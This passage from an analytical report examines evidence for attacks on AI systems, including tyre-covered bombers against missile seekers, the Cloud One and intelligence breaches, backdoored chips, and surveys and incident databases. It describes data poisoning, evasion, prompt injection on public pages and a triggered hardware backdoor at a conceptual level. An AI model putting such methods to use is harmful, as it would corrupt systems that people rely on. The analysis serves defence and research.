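A year later, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, discussed the tyres while speaking about AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that she gave the example of an overhead picture of an aircraft with tyres on its wings and said that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

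The remarks quoted in the article don't confirm the purpose of the tyres, although according to its headline the US military had confirmed it. Moore described the effect of tyres on software. She didn't say how she knew what the Russians intended, and she gave no test results or examples from combat.

Moore may also have been talking about a different kind of system. The War Zone's theory concerns a missile that compares the scene with a stored image, which its owner could adapt by loading a new picture of a bomber with tyres on it. Moore talked about models that users retrain by labelling new pictures, which better describes software that searches aerial or satellite photographs for aircraft.

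This difference affects whether the tyres count as an attack on AI. A missile can match images without a trained model, using arithmetic like that in the example, and fooling such a missile does not deceive an AI system. If the Russians wanted to fool a trained detector, the tyres were a form of evasion. In 2023 The War Zone had no proof that Ukraine's long-range drones could recognise targets in a similar way. By 2024 it reported that AI-driven targeting was beginning to appear on Ukraine's battlefield, so the tyres may have become useful against trained models even if the Russians first put them out for another reason.

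Nobody has shown publicly that the tyres worked. The War Zone called their effectiveness unknown in 2023, and its later article mentions no missile that missed a bomber because of them. Even a bomber's survival in a strike would be weak evidence without the missile's sensor recording, because missiles miss for many reasons.

The laboratory evidence makes some effect plausible. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on a car's roof alone caused most of the drop in the detector's score, so a covering can confuse a model even if nobody has computed its pattern for that purpose. But their detector looked for cars in ordinary colour pictures, and the results may not carry over to bombers seen in infrared.

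The tyres are a borderline case. The Russians most likely wanted them to deceive some kind of machine, but nobody has shown that the machine used a trained model.

#### Retraining and decoys

Moore used the tyres to argue for faster retraining. If a force needs six months to teach its model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and confuse it again. She wanted troops to be able to label new pictures themselves and send them back for retraining.

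RAND's experiment with radar reflectors supports part of Moore's argument, since retraining restored nearly all of the detector's accuracy. But the defenders must first notice that the enemy has changed something, which is hard if people check only the model's output. Her proposal would also let many more people add labelled pictures to the training data. A disloyal soldier, or an intruder with a stolen account, could use that access to poison the model.

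The Russians have also tried to create false targets. They painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to real aircraft, and the outline of a submarine at a naval base, with a fake sail (the tower on top of the hull). The War Zone thinks they probably wanted to confuse imaging seekers or lure them away from real targets. It bases this mainly on how the paintings look, but they could also fool a person glancing at a satellite photograph.

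In August 2024, General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said that nobody would mistake an inflatable F-35 fighter for a real one, because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. He thought that simple decoys would no longer work, and that a good one would have to imitate the aircraft's signature and the normal pattern of activity around it.

Allvin seems to have trusted the algorithms more than Moore did, but they may both be right. A model that examines a single picture can mistake a painted bomber for a real one, but an analyst or a program that compares pictures from several weeks can detect that it never moves. A missile has no time to make that comparison in its last seconds of flight, so a cheap decoy that no longer fools the people who planned the strike could still fool the missile.

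### Jamming and the drone's radio links

An infrared seeker gives off no radio signal and doesn't need one to recognise its target, so The War Zone describes such seekers as immune to radio jamming. For the same reason, jamming a drone isn't an attack on its AI.

If the reconnaissance drone recognises vehicles with its onboard computer, jamming the control link does not make the model's labels less accurate. False satellite signals may send the drone to the wrong place, but the model will still correctly label what is there.

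The distinction is less obvious if the model runs on a computer on the ground. Jamming the video link then leaves the model with nothing to analyse until the jamming stops. But it would also stop a person from watching the video, so it is still electronic warfare. However, an intruder who took over the link and sent altered video to the ground station would be attacking the AI system itself.

Counting every jammed drone as an attack on military AI would mainly measure how often armies use jammers. But jamming indirectly increases the risk of such attacks, because it gives armies a reason to put recognition software on the drone itself, where it can work without a radio link. The more armies rely on that software, the more an enemy gains from misleading the drone's camera.

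### The break-in at Cloud One

Cloud One is the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. The Air Force launched it in 2017 to run its software on servers from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. In 2023 it hosted about 100 applications, according to FedScoop's *Cloud One*, a commentary by the platform's leaders. These included one that aircrew use to report faulty equipment and one that tracks the training and health of more than 1,600 military dogs.

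Other applications matter more in a war. Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, published on 27 November 2026, mentions a command system that combines air defence radar data from across North America. Another application tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations.

Three people told Reuters that hackers had breached Cloud One. Two of them said staff had discovered the intrusion within the previous month or so, while upgrading the platform. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they had got or whether they had stolen anything.

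One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform that administrators use to manage everything running on it. From there, they can typically start and stop servers, copy stored files and decide who may open them. The source said intruders with this access could in theory check the status of military aircraft or the movement of spare parts. It was unclear whether these intruders had done so.

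An intruder with full powers over a control plane could copy the model behind any AI application on the platform, or replace it with an altered one, without finding a flaw in the application itself. Similarly, an intruder in Lilli's database could have rewritten the assistant's instructions. But access to a control plane can be limited, and some accounts may only be able to view settings. The examples that Reuters' source gave involve reading information rather than changing it.

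#### A "big deal" or a "minor nuisance"

One of Reuters' sources called a breach of Cloud One "a big deal". A source told the Associated Press (2026) that it was a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical systems, and that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat.

Both sources were anonymous, and their statements don't directly contradict each other. An intrusion into such an important platform is alarming when staff first discover it, even if they later conclude that the intruders did little. Someone in government may also want to reassure the public, and someone frustrated by the platform's security may want to alarm people.

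The Air Force appears to have taken the matter seriously. According to Reuters' sources, it stopped moving more office software to Cloud One and took administrator rights away from some users. It also blocked updates to applications already on the platform, so staff could not fix newly disclosed flaws in them. Investigators asked Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to assess the damage. The Associated Press reports that two White House councils were also investigating.

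These measures are weaker evidence of actual damage, because careful defenders restrict a system before they know what an intruder has done.

The dates make it harder to see the incident as minor. The Associated Press reports that the hackers got in early in 2026, while Reuters' sources put the discovery in roughly October or November. If both are right, the intruders may have had access for more than six months, and investigators would need good records for the whole period to establish that they did nothing important. The sources may also have been describing different stages of the intrusion, or one of them may have been wrong.

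The break-in itself probably happened, although the Air Force declined to comment. IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked* (2026) notes that the Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the break-in, and that a source had confirmed some details to Federal News Network. The strongest evidence is from the Associated Press's source, who played down the damage but said hackers had got in.

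In 2023 Cloud One's leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against about 10 million attempted intrusions a year. Even if that was true at the time, it was a poor guide to the future, because a defence that stopped 99.99999% of 10 million attempts would still let one through. The defenders could also count only the attempts they had detected, so an intruder who went unnoticed would not have lowered the percentage.

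If the reports are accurate, this was a real-world attack on a military computing platform, but there is not enough evidence to call it an attack on an AI system. None of the reports mentions a trained model on Cloud One or describes a change to an AI model or to how any weapon works. IBTimes UK notes that they also don't establish that the hackers entered the air defence or munitions applications.

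### The breach of an intelligence analysis system

Three days before the Cloud One story, The New York Times reported that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had found an intrusion into a system for analysing open-source intelligence (Volz, Pager and Barnes, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*). Open-source intelligence is information from public or commercial sources, such as social media posts, satellite images and data that companies sell. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images and maps, was also affected.

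Officials said the intruders had not reached classified material. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* reports that the breach took place several weeks before it became public and that a source called the exposure limited. The agencies didn't announce what information the intruders had seen or how they got in.

#### Whether the system used AI

American agencies use AI for this kind of work. *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024), an article in the CIA's journal, mentions OSIRIS, a tool that applies generative AI to open-source material and has been available to American intelligence agencies since 2023. In 2024 ABC News' *Takeaways* reported that thousands of analysts at 18 agencies were using it. OSIRIS runs on several commercial models, writes summaries with notes on their sources, and has a chatbot for follow-up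 questions.

No report identifies OSIRIS as the breached system or says that the breached system used AI. Both systems handle unclassified material from public and commercial sources, and more than one agency used each. But intelligence agencies have other tools for open-source work, so these similarities are weak evidence that the two are the same.

Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) explains that search histories, saved queries and analysts' notes could reveal what an agency is tracking, though nobody has confirmed that the intruders saw any. If the system did contain a language model, the intruders may also have gained analysts' conversations with it, which could reveal even more because follow-up questions show what an analyst doesn't know and what he considers important.

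An attacker could also try to influence such a tool without breaking in, by planting a prompt injection on a public page the tool is likely to collect. The agency's records would then contain no unauthorised login.

#### AI as the attackers' tool

Reports of the breach describe AI as a tool on the attackers' side. Officials believe they used Artex, a program that uses a language model to automate penetration tests. A Chinese engineer released it publicly in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) describes an FBI warning of 13 November that attackers had been misusing Artex since at least August. In some cases, they had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

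A break-in carried out with such a tool is not necessarily an attack on an AI system. It is also unproven that the intruders used Artex in this case, because the FBI did not say in its warning how they entered the intelligence system.

The tool also doesn't identify the attackers. Anyone could download Artex, and copies remained available after the engineer removed the original in October, so its author's nationality is very weak evidence about who used it. Early clues reportedly pointed to China, but it was unclear whether the Chinese government was involved.

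Attackers also reportedly used Artex in a recent intrusion at Cyber Defense Command, the organisation that the Associated Press credits with containing the Cloud One breach. A source called that intrusion low-impact. So far nobody has publicly established a connection between the three cases, though their timing could suggest a single campaign against the American military and intelligence agencies. The many other intrusions at federal agencies in November make a coincidence more plausible.

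### Suspected tampering with weapons components

Military systems are often harder to reach from outside than a cloud platform. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* cites a report from Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, which says that weapons have few openings for an attacker and use unusual technologies. The Pentagon's own tests showed that this protection is incomplete, but it gives attackers a reason to tamper with a part before the weapon's maker installs it.

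Olejnik quotes the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, on "instances that may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems via malicious insertion". Olejnik describes this as unconfirmed and doesn't name the report it comes from. The most likely source is the final report of the board's Task Force on Cyber Supply Chain, which deals with the microelectronics in weapons. The task force stopped gathering information in May 2016 (Defense Science Board, 2017), so any such incidents would have happened before then.

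"Malicious insertion" means adding a harmful component, circuit or piece of code to something the target will use. An altered chip could work normally until it received a certain signal, then shut down or produce false results. Ordinary tests would probably miss the alteration, as they miss a backdoor in a model, because the testers don't know the trigger.

According to CyberScoop, the task force warned that weapons already in service might contain such backdoors. Almost all of them had been developed and put into use without a formal plan to protect them. Weapons also keep the same design for many years, which would give an attacker time to prepare a compromised spare part that fits. The task force concluded that the Pentagon could not afford to solve the problem by building and running its own chip factory.

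The board's remark is weak evidence that anyone has attacked a weapon in use. The board says only that the incidents "may have been" attacks, and it calls them unsuccessful. The remark doesn't identify a weapon, part or culprit. A dishonest dealer who sells worn-out chips as new for profit can also cause unexplained failures. To distinguish sabotage from fraud, an investigator would have to examine the chip and find a function that has no legitimate purpose.

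It also doesn't mention AI, but a trained model needs a chip to run on, and someone could tamper with that chip in a way that tests of the model wouldn't detect. Suppose a hidden circuit in the reconnaissance drone's computer changed the label "tank" to "truck" whenever it received a certain radio signal. The developers could check every number in the model file and run the model on another computer without finding anything wrong. But the circuit's designer would have to know how the drone's software stores its labels, which a later update might change. A chip that simply stopped working on command would be much easier to design, and it would be just as harmful to a weapon without AI.

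## Surveys and collections of incidents

A single case can show that someone has attacked an AI system, but not how common such attacks are. To estimate that, researchers have surveyed the people who build and run AI systems and collected published reports of incidents.

### Interviews at 28 organisations

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, mostly in the United States and Europe. The interviewers, who worked at Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and none were start-ups. Most worked in security-sensitive fields, including ten in cybersecurity.

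The interviewers asked each organisation which of 11 attacks would affect it most. Ten chose data poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because of the fame of the Tay case, which a financial technology company mentioned in its answer. If so, the most common fear came partly from a case in which nobody has established that poisoning took place. Nobody chose attacks through software dependencies or the supply chain, though criminals have since used such an attack against LiteLLM's users.

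Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The paper does not report how many attacks the organisations had suffered. A count would have been unreliable, because most of the security engineers had no means of detecting an attack on a model.

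### A questionnaire for 139 practitioners

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Kathrin Grosse, who later led the survey on attackers' access, Bieringer and colleagues asked about attacks directly. They first approached people they knew, then messaged members of online communities for machine learning practitioners. They didn't pay participants. The anonymous form was filled in by 139 people, whose organisations came from at least 26 countries.

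The main question was "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" It didn't specify a time period or define "circumvention." Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, answered yes. The researchers then asked each of them to describe the most severe case.

| What the respondent described | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data poisoning | 2 |
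| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Stolen computing power, intercepted communications or a botnet | 4 |
| Too little to tell what had happened | 9 |

Only five respondents, or 3.6%, described an attack on the learning itself. Two of those cases, in which self-driving vehicles misread images, are doubtful because the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third evasion case, people spammed a system to improve their job searches.

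One of the two poisoning reports is vague, but the other is among the most informative answers in the survey. It describes how employees of a partner company, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. Comiter had worried about enemies exploiting outside labelling firms, but these labellers acted for their own reasons.

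#### How much 139 answers can settle

A 95% interval gives an idea of how far chance alone could have moved these percentages. If x of n people say yes, and p = x/n, a standard formula due to the statistician Edwin Wilson puts the limits of the interval at

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For the 24 people who reported any circumvention, the interval runs from 11.9% to 24.4%. For the five who described an attack on machine learning, it runs from 1.5% to 8.1%. Without the two doubtful vehicle cases, it runs from 0.7% to 6.2%, so the survey can't distinguish a world where 1 practitioner in 135 has seen such an attack from one where 1 in 16 has.

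Even that is too optimistic, because the formula assumes a random sample. Nine people saw the form and declined because they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to their work, which probably raised the share of respondents reporting attacks. Another declined because of confidentiality, which may have lowered it. About 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience, and Grosse and colleagues think this may have led these respondents to underestimate attacks. A wider interval can't correct for these errors, because nobody knows how large they are.

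The five cases also undercount what the respondents had seen. Eight people reported more than four circumventions but were asked to describe only the worst. Another respondent, answering a different question, described evasion that isn't among the five. Users tested comments to learn which ones would trigger the abuse and spam filters, then shared what they had learned. If the machines whose computing power was stolen ran models, that theft was also an attack on an AI system in this report's broader sense, like the mining on Ray clusters.

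The researchers also asked how relevant various attacks were, and included an invented one in which altered training data deletes a model before it is trained. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks on average, but some called it a serious concern. A few of the yes answers in any survey of this kind are therefore probably meaningless, which matters a lot when the result depends on five people.

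### Larger surveys and broader definitions

The British government runs an annual survey with a far better sample. The research company Ipsos conducted the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, questioning a representative sample of organisations between August and December 2025. In the previous 12 months, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack, and 38% had experienced phishing.

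The survey's summary has no separate figure for attacks on AI systems. It reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of those had security practices for managing its risks. The rest may be like the organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed, and might not recognise an attack on a model. DSIT warns that all its figures leave out attacks that organisations didn't notice or didn't want to report.

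IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) summarises a study of 602 organisations, which the Ponemon Institute conducted and IBM sponsored and analysed. More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. This figure is easy to confuse with the "one in five" in the title, which refers to breaches in which attackers used AI as a tool.

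All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, so the 20% is a share of victims. The government's survey and IBM's study cover very different events, so multiplying this 20% by the government's 43% does not give a sound estimate (about 9%) of the share of businesses that suffer an attack on their AI each year. The average British breach in IBM's study cost £3.13 million, while about 95% of the affected businesses in the government's survey put the cost of their most disruptive breach at £4,000 or less.

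IBM's study is more useful for its breakdown of causes than for its total. Compromised applications, plug-ins and programming interfaces accounted for 27% of the breaches that targeted AI, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%. This fits the recorded attacks on Ray and Langflow, where the intruders got in through ordinary software. IBM sells security services, but bias is less of a concern in the breakdown than in the total because the company gains little from exaggerating one cause over another.

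#### Gartner's 41%

The research company Gartner found that 41% of organisations had experienced some form of AI security incident, according to VentureBeat. Only 27% of the incidents were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure, while 60% were data compromises by an internal party. An employee pasting customers' records into a chatbot might well count as such a compromise, so the 41% may include organisations that nobody attacked.

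If every affected organisation had exactly one incident, the share of organisations that suffered a malicious attack would be 0.41 × 0.27, or about 11%, which is lower than the 17.3% who reported a circumvention to Grosse and colleagues. The real share could be higher or lower, because some organisations may have had many incidents and others one. "Infrastructure" may also include server attacks that did not affect a model.

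The same article reports that 77% of companies in a study by HiddenLayer had identified AI-related breaches, while the rest were unsure whether anyone had attacked their models. In the government's survey, by contrast, more than half of businesses reported no breach of any kind. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI models, and the most likely explanation for its result is that it defined a breach very broadly.

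VentureBeat also cites a 2023 Gartner report for the claim that nearly 30% of organisations using AI have experienced data poisoning. The same article includes a forecast that 30% of AI cyberattacks will use poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial samples. The first claim may be a garbled version of this forecast, since the two are so similar. Two of the 139 practitioners described poisoning, though about 40 could have done so if nearly 30% had seen it.

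### How the collections are built

Collections of incidents avoid some of these problems, because a reader can look up each case and judge it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections, with counts updated to July 2026. Five are most directly relevant to attacks.

| Collection | Entries in July 2026 | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | Incidents found mostly by software in published reports |
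| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Harms and near-harms, largely from the press |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Over 1,500 | Weaknesses and failures of models |
| Grosse and colleagues' set | 32 | Earlier reports and newly collected incidents |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Attacks from research papers and the press |

The largest and least selective collection is a tracker run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as mostly automated and growing by about 330 reports a month. Automation makes errors more likely, and the OECD's AI-generated summary of the Copilot flaw probably contained one. Bieringer and colleagues found ChatGPT of limited use for sorting incidents into categories they had devised, although different people sorted the incidents fairly consistently.

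Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and editors review it, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the cases come primarily from news and trade media. An entry records an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, whether or not anyone attacked the system. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a stock market crash caused by a trading program, and a wrongful arrest to which face recognition contributed. No one has shown that any of these involved an attack on an AI system.

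AVID is organised around weaknesses, and it covers ethics and performance as well as security. One of its reports describes a program that rates the mood of a text and gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by a country's name. The fault is worth recording, but it did not involve an attacker.

MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK reference work, also maintains ATLAS, which applies the same approach to AI. ATLAS divides an attack into stages, from gathering information about a model to stealing it or corrupting its output. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues proposed adding attacks on machine learning to ATT&CK, and wanted researchers to register each new type of attack they published. Such a collection helps defenders prepare because it includes methods that criminals haven't yet adopted, but this also means that not all of its entries can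 be counted as attacks in the wild.

#### The set of 32 incidents

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) is a narrower study that combines earlier reports with newly collected incidents. It analyses the attackers' targets and goals, the causes, and what might have prevented each incident. Many of the incidents happened because organisations had not followed established good practice in security and privacy. The paper suggests that restricting access to a model may help against direct attacks, but it found little research on what good practice would be.

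The researchers also complain that published reports leave out crucial facts about the company and its AI application, so nobody can properly investigate the attacker's motives or work out how to avoid a similar incident. Bieringer and colleagues list this set as the only one of the nine that draws on anonymous reports, which is part of the difficulty. A company may admit more when nobody can identify it, but outsiders then can't check its account.

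Thirty-two cases are enough to find recurring mistakes, but they are too few, and were chosen too unsystematically, to show which mistakes are most common across the industry.

#### Attacks, accidents and demonstrations

None of the five collections appears to publish a count that separates malicious attacks from accidents and researchers' demonstrations. The AI Incident Database has optional fields that could make such a count possible, including one for the attacker's intent. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in these fields inconsistently, and that most reports have only basic details such as a title, a date and the organisation involved. To produce a count, someone would have to read and classify more than 1,500 entries, and cases like Tay or the self-driving cars in Grosse's survey would still be hard to categorise.

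*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) narrowed 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database to 320 by removing duplicates and keeping only those that could be linked to 47 AI companies. Not all of the 320 are attacks, because, as the paper notes, the database's idea of security also includes harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

Large totals of "attacks" are suspect for the same reason. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a figure of 500 adversarial attacks, 53.6% of them aimed at models, from an analysis of a dataset named after MITRE ATLAS. ATLAS itself had only 31 case studies in July 2026, so the 500 cannot be documented cases of that kind.

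### Why the counts can't give a rate

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, where reporting and studying accidents made airlines much safer. Aviation authorities can also calculate the number of crashes per flight because they know how many flights take off, but nobody has a comparable total for AI systems.

Suppose that owners run N systems in a year and attackers hit a share a of them, once each. Owners notice a share d of the attacks, and a share r of the noticed attacks becomes public. A collection that missed no public case would then contain

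C = N × a × d × r

attacks. A researcher who wants to know a has only C. If C is 100, owners notice half of all attacks and one noticed attack in five becomes public, there were 1,000 attacks. If owners notice one in ten and one in fifty of those becomes public, there were 50,000. Both assumptions are plausible, and either total would still have to be divided by the unknown N.

Growth in the number of recorded incidents is also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database had 759 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), and 1,366 in March 2026, an increase of 80% in a year and a half. Over the same period many more people began to use AI and more journalists wrote about it, so the number would probably have risen even if each system had become safer. The other researchers extracted 1,130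 entries running to December 2024, almost 50% more than the total three months earlier, but their count included duplicates.

Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website for their March 2026 paper, but Bieringer and colleagues give more than 1,500 entries for July. Either a very large batch of entries was added in the meantime or the two groups counted different things.

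Press attention also determines which attacks get into a collection. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports on its 1,366 incidents, an average of about four each. It has 28 reports on Tay but only two on the theft from Grok's wallet. If a company quietly repaired a poisoned fraud detector, the attack would probably have no entry.

Bieringer and colleagues now define an AI security incident as an event that affects an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. *Position*, the earlier paper by many of the same people, also included events that only might affect a system. CodeWall's test of Lilli fits the earlier definition easily, but it might not fit the newer one, since nobody has shown that it harmed anyone. The newer definition doesn't require an attacker, so a power cut that shuts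 down an AI system and damages property could qualify.

### What experts believe

Some people claim to know of attacks that no collection contains. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, told SIGNAL magazine in 2022 that he believed real adversaries had attacked AI systems in the wild. He based this on conversations with engineers who worked on commercial AI. "People are very reluctant to talk about when they've been attacked," he said in the article, which CSET republished. "It's more of a nod and a wink."

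This is hearsay, but Lohn was in a good position to hear it. Engineers often learn of an attack long before the public does, and they may have signed agreements that stop them from describing it, so a hint to a trusted researcher is about as much as one could expect from them. Lohn also claimed only that such attacks had happened, so a single true story would make him right.

There are also reasons for caution. An engineer who hints at an attack may be thinking of an authorised test, a failed attempt or an unexplained malfunction, like the vehicle errors in Grosse's survey. Several engineers may have heard the same story. Lohn was also trying to get policymakers to take the hacking of AI more seriously, and the article's examples of "real-world attacks" are experiments on Teslas by researchers at Tencent and McAfee.

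Later evidence has proved Lohn right on the main point. Apruzzese and colleagues found criminals evading a phishing detector in the same year, and thieves have since deceived Meta's assistant and Bankr's trading bot. But Lohn's testimony doesn't show how often attacks occur, because he didn't say how many engineers he had asked or how many had hinted at attacks. One practitioner in Grosse's survey had a different impression, writing that traditional cyberattacks still seemed most common, even against AI, and that evasion and poisoning were less common.

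Neal Ziring, then technical director of the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in January 2022 that research on detecting attacks on AI was "far less mature" than research on carrying them out. He could judge this from published work as well as from inside the agency, so his statement is stronger testimony than a guess about secret cases. It supports a low value of d in the formula, at least for that time, but it isn't evidence of whether there were many attacks to detect.

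Lohn's engineers worked on commercial products, so his remarks add almost nothing to the evidence about attacks on weapons. People who might know of such attacks have even stronger reasons to keep quiet.

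## Why so few investigations are published

An investigation can be published only if someone notices the attack, realises that the AI was the target, and has the records needed to explain what happened. Even then, people who know of attacks on military AI have strong reasons to keep quiet.

### From the first warning sign to a public account

In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses a model to estimate repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. Fraudsters discover that smearing mud around a dent makes the model overestimate the damage, and they submit 300 claims with such photographs over a year.

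An insurer may not notice an attack on its model, because payouts vary from month to month anyway and each claim looks ordinary. An analyst who sees that payouts have risen will probably suspect first that the model has become less accurate, perhaps because newer cars have more expensive parts. If the company retrains the model on recent claims and the losses fall, it will have stopped the attack without learning that there was one.

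Suppose instead that the analyst suspects fraud. To find out how the fraudsters fooled the model, investigators need the photographs, the model's estimates and the exact version of the model that produced those estimates. If the company deletes photographs after paying a claim, or overwrites the model at each update, investigators can't repeat the estimates. They may still prove that the claimants lied about the damage, but the police will then treat the case as ordinary insurance fraud, and their file may not mention AI.

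Even a company that understands exactly what happened has little reason to publish it. An article about the attack could attract imitators before the developers had retrained the model. The company's insurer might recover some of its money through a private settlement that forbids both sides to discuss the case. If the law requires the company to inform a regulator, it can do so in a letter that the public never sees.

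The best-documented civilian cases mostly left traces that the systems' owners could not hide. The people who hijacked Instagram accounts posted messages from them, and Meta had to write to state authorities. The theft from Grok's wallet is recorded on a public blockchain, and the malicious versions of LiteLLM were on a public registry. The intrusion at Hugging Face left fewer public traces, but the company announced it three days after the intruders' activity ended. The insurance fraud would have left no public trace, so published cases probably overrepresent attacks that outsiders can see.

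### Gaps in the Pentagon's records

Armed forces have more formal procedures than an insurer, but their records can be just as poor. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) examined about 12,000 reports that 24 Pentagon organisations had entered in a central database of cyber incidents between 2015 and 2021. Of these reports, 91% lacked the date on which staff discovered the incident. Staff must file a report within 6 to 24 hours of discovery, so nobody can check whether they met the deadline without that date. In 68% of the reports, staff had not recorded how the attacker got in, such as through a software flaw or by deceiving an employee.

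Part of the cause was how incidents were recorded. The Pentagon's manual requires 46 pieces of information about each incident, but the database made only 13 of them compulsory and had no field for some of the others. Two organisations, which together had entered 69% of the incidents, added each incident only after resolving it.

For an estimated 47% of the incidents reported from 2015 to 2020, GAO found no evidence that staff had told the appropriate leaders, though they may have done so without keeping a record. The Pentagon also requires a separate report on any critical incident, such as suspected enemy activity on its networks. At eight organisations, the auditors identified 30 intrusions and denial-of-service attacks that should have had such a report, but 29 had none.

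These figures cover all kinds of cyber incident, and GAO gives no separate count of attacks on AI. The Pentagon's categories would also tend to hide them. In GAO's breakdown, 98% of incidents involve malicious software, and the rest are denial-of-service attacks and intrusions with ordinary-user or administrator access. Poisoning the drone's training photographs through a stolen account would probably count as a user-level intrusion. Using a painted tarpaulin to make the drone miss a truck would not be counted at all, because the Pentagon defines a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks.

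By January 2026, GAO considered four of its six recommendations implemented. One of the four was to make someone responsible for overseeing incident reports, which the Pentagon did partly through an August 2023 instruction. The two still open were to make the database follow the rules and to write detailed procedures for critical incidents. The Pentagon had expected to finish both in June 2025.

So the Pentagon may not have a reliable count of attacks on its AI systems even in its classified records.

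### Military secrecy and its defenders

When a military knows about an attack or a weakness, it usually withholds the details. GAO left out the names of the weapons in its 2018 report on penetration tests, and the Pentagon reviewed the report for security before GAO could publish it. Members of Congress were to get the full findings in a classified briefing.

In a standard reply to Reuters about the reported break-in at Cloud One, the Air Force said that it "does not comment on the security posture, vulnerabilities or operational status" of specific systems. Cloud One's current contractor, Leidos, referred questions back to the Air Force, and its predecessor, SAIC, did not respond. A blanket refusal makes some sense, because if the Air Force denied every false report of a break-in and declined to comment only on the true ones, its silence would confirm them. But this also means that outsiders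 can't tell from the refusal whether the break-in happened.

The main argument for secrecy is that a published investigation shows an enemy what works. This is especially persuasive for attacks on recognition models, because the enemy otherwise lacks feedback on whether they succeeded. If a public report revealed that a drone had missed a truck under a painted tarpaulin, the enemy could paint a hundred more tarpaulins, and if it revealed that the drone had recognised the truck, the enemy would know to try something else.

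Fixing a weakness in a weapon can also take a long time. GAO found in 2018 that some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular locations. An enemy might therefore be able to exploit a published weakness for months.

Secrecy also hinders the defenders. In the same report, GAO described barriers that kept the Pentagon from sharing information about weaknesses and threats between weapons programmes, and even within them. If staff on one programme discover that a pattern fools their recognition model, staff on another programme that uses a similar model may not be told.

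Critics of secrecy can point to three compromises: restricted sharing, delayed release and anonymised totals. Restricted sharing gives information only to the people who need it. Olejnik wants governments to have a process for finding and fixing flaws in weapons, and possibly for telling allies about them. Telling allies would help them protect themselves without informing the enemy, unless somebody leaks the information. It would not help researchers or voters judge whether such weapons are safe to deploy.

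Delaying publication gives a system's owner time to repair a weakness first. In 2021 the Pentagon released a declassified briefing that identified cybersecurity risks in several systems, including a missile warning system, a guided missile and the B-2 bomber. Olejnik writes that the technical details stayed classified, even for flaws that engineers had fixed. A long delay can be justified, because weapons stay in service for decades and a trick that fooled one recognition model may still work on its successor.

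Anonymised totals are the easiest compromise to defend, because GAO has already published some. Its 2022 report gives the number of incidents for each year, from 3,880 in 2015 down to 948 in 2021, although the details and the affected organisations are classified. Very small totals could still help an attacker. If the Pentagon announced a single attack on a recognition model in 2026, an enemy who had tried exactly once that year would learn that someone had noticed. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by publishing one total for several years.

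### Reporting duties in the European Union

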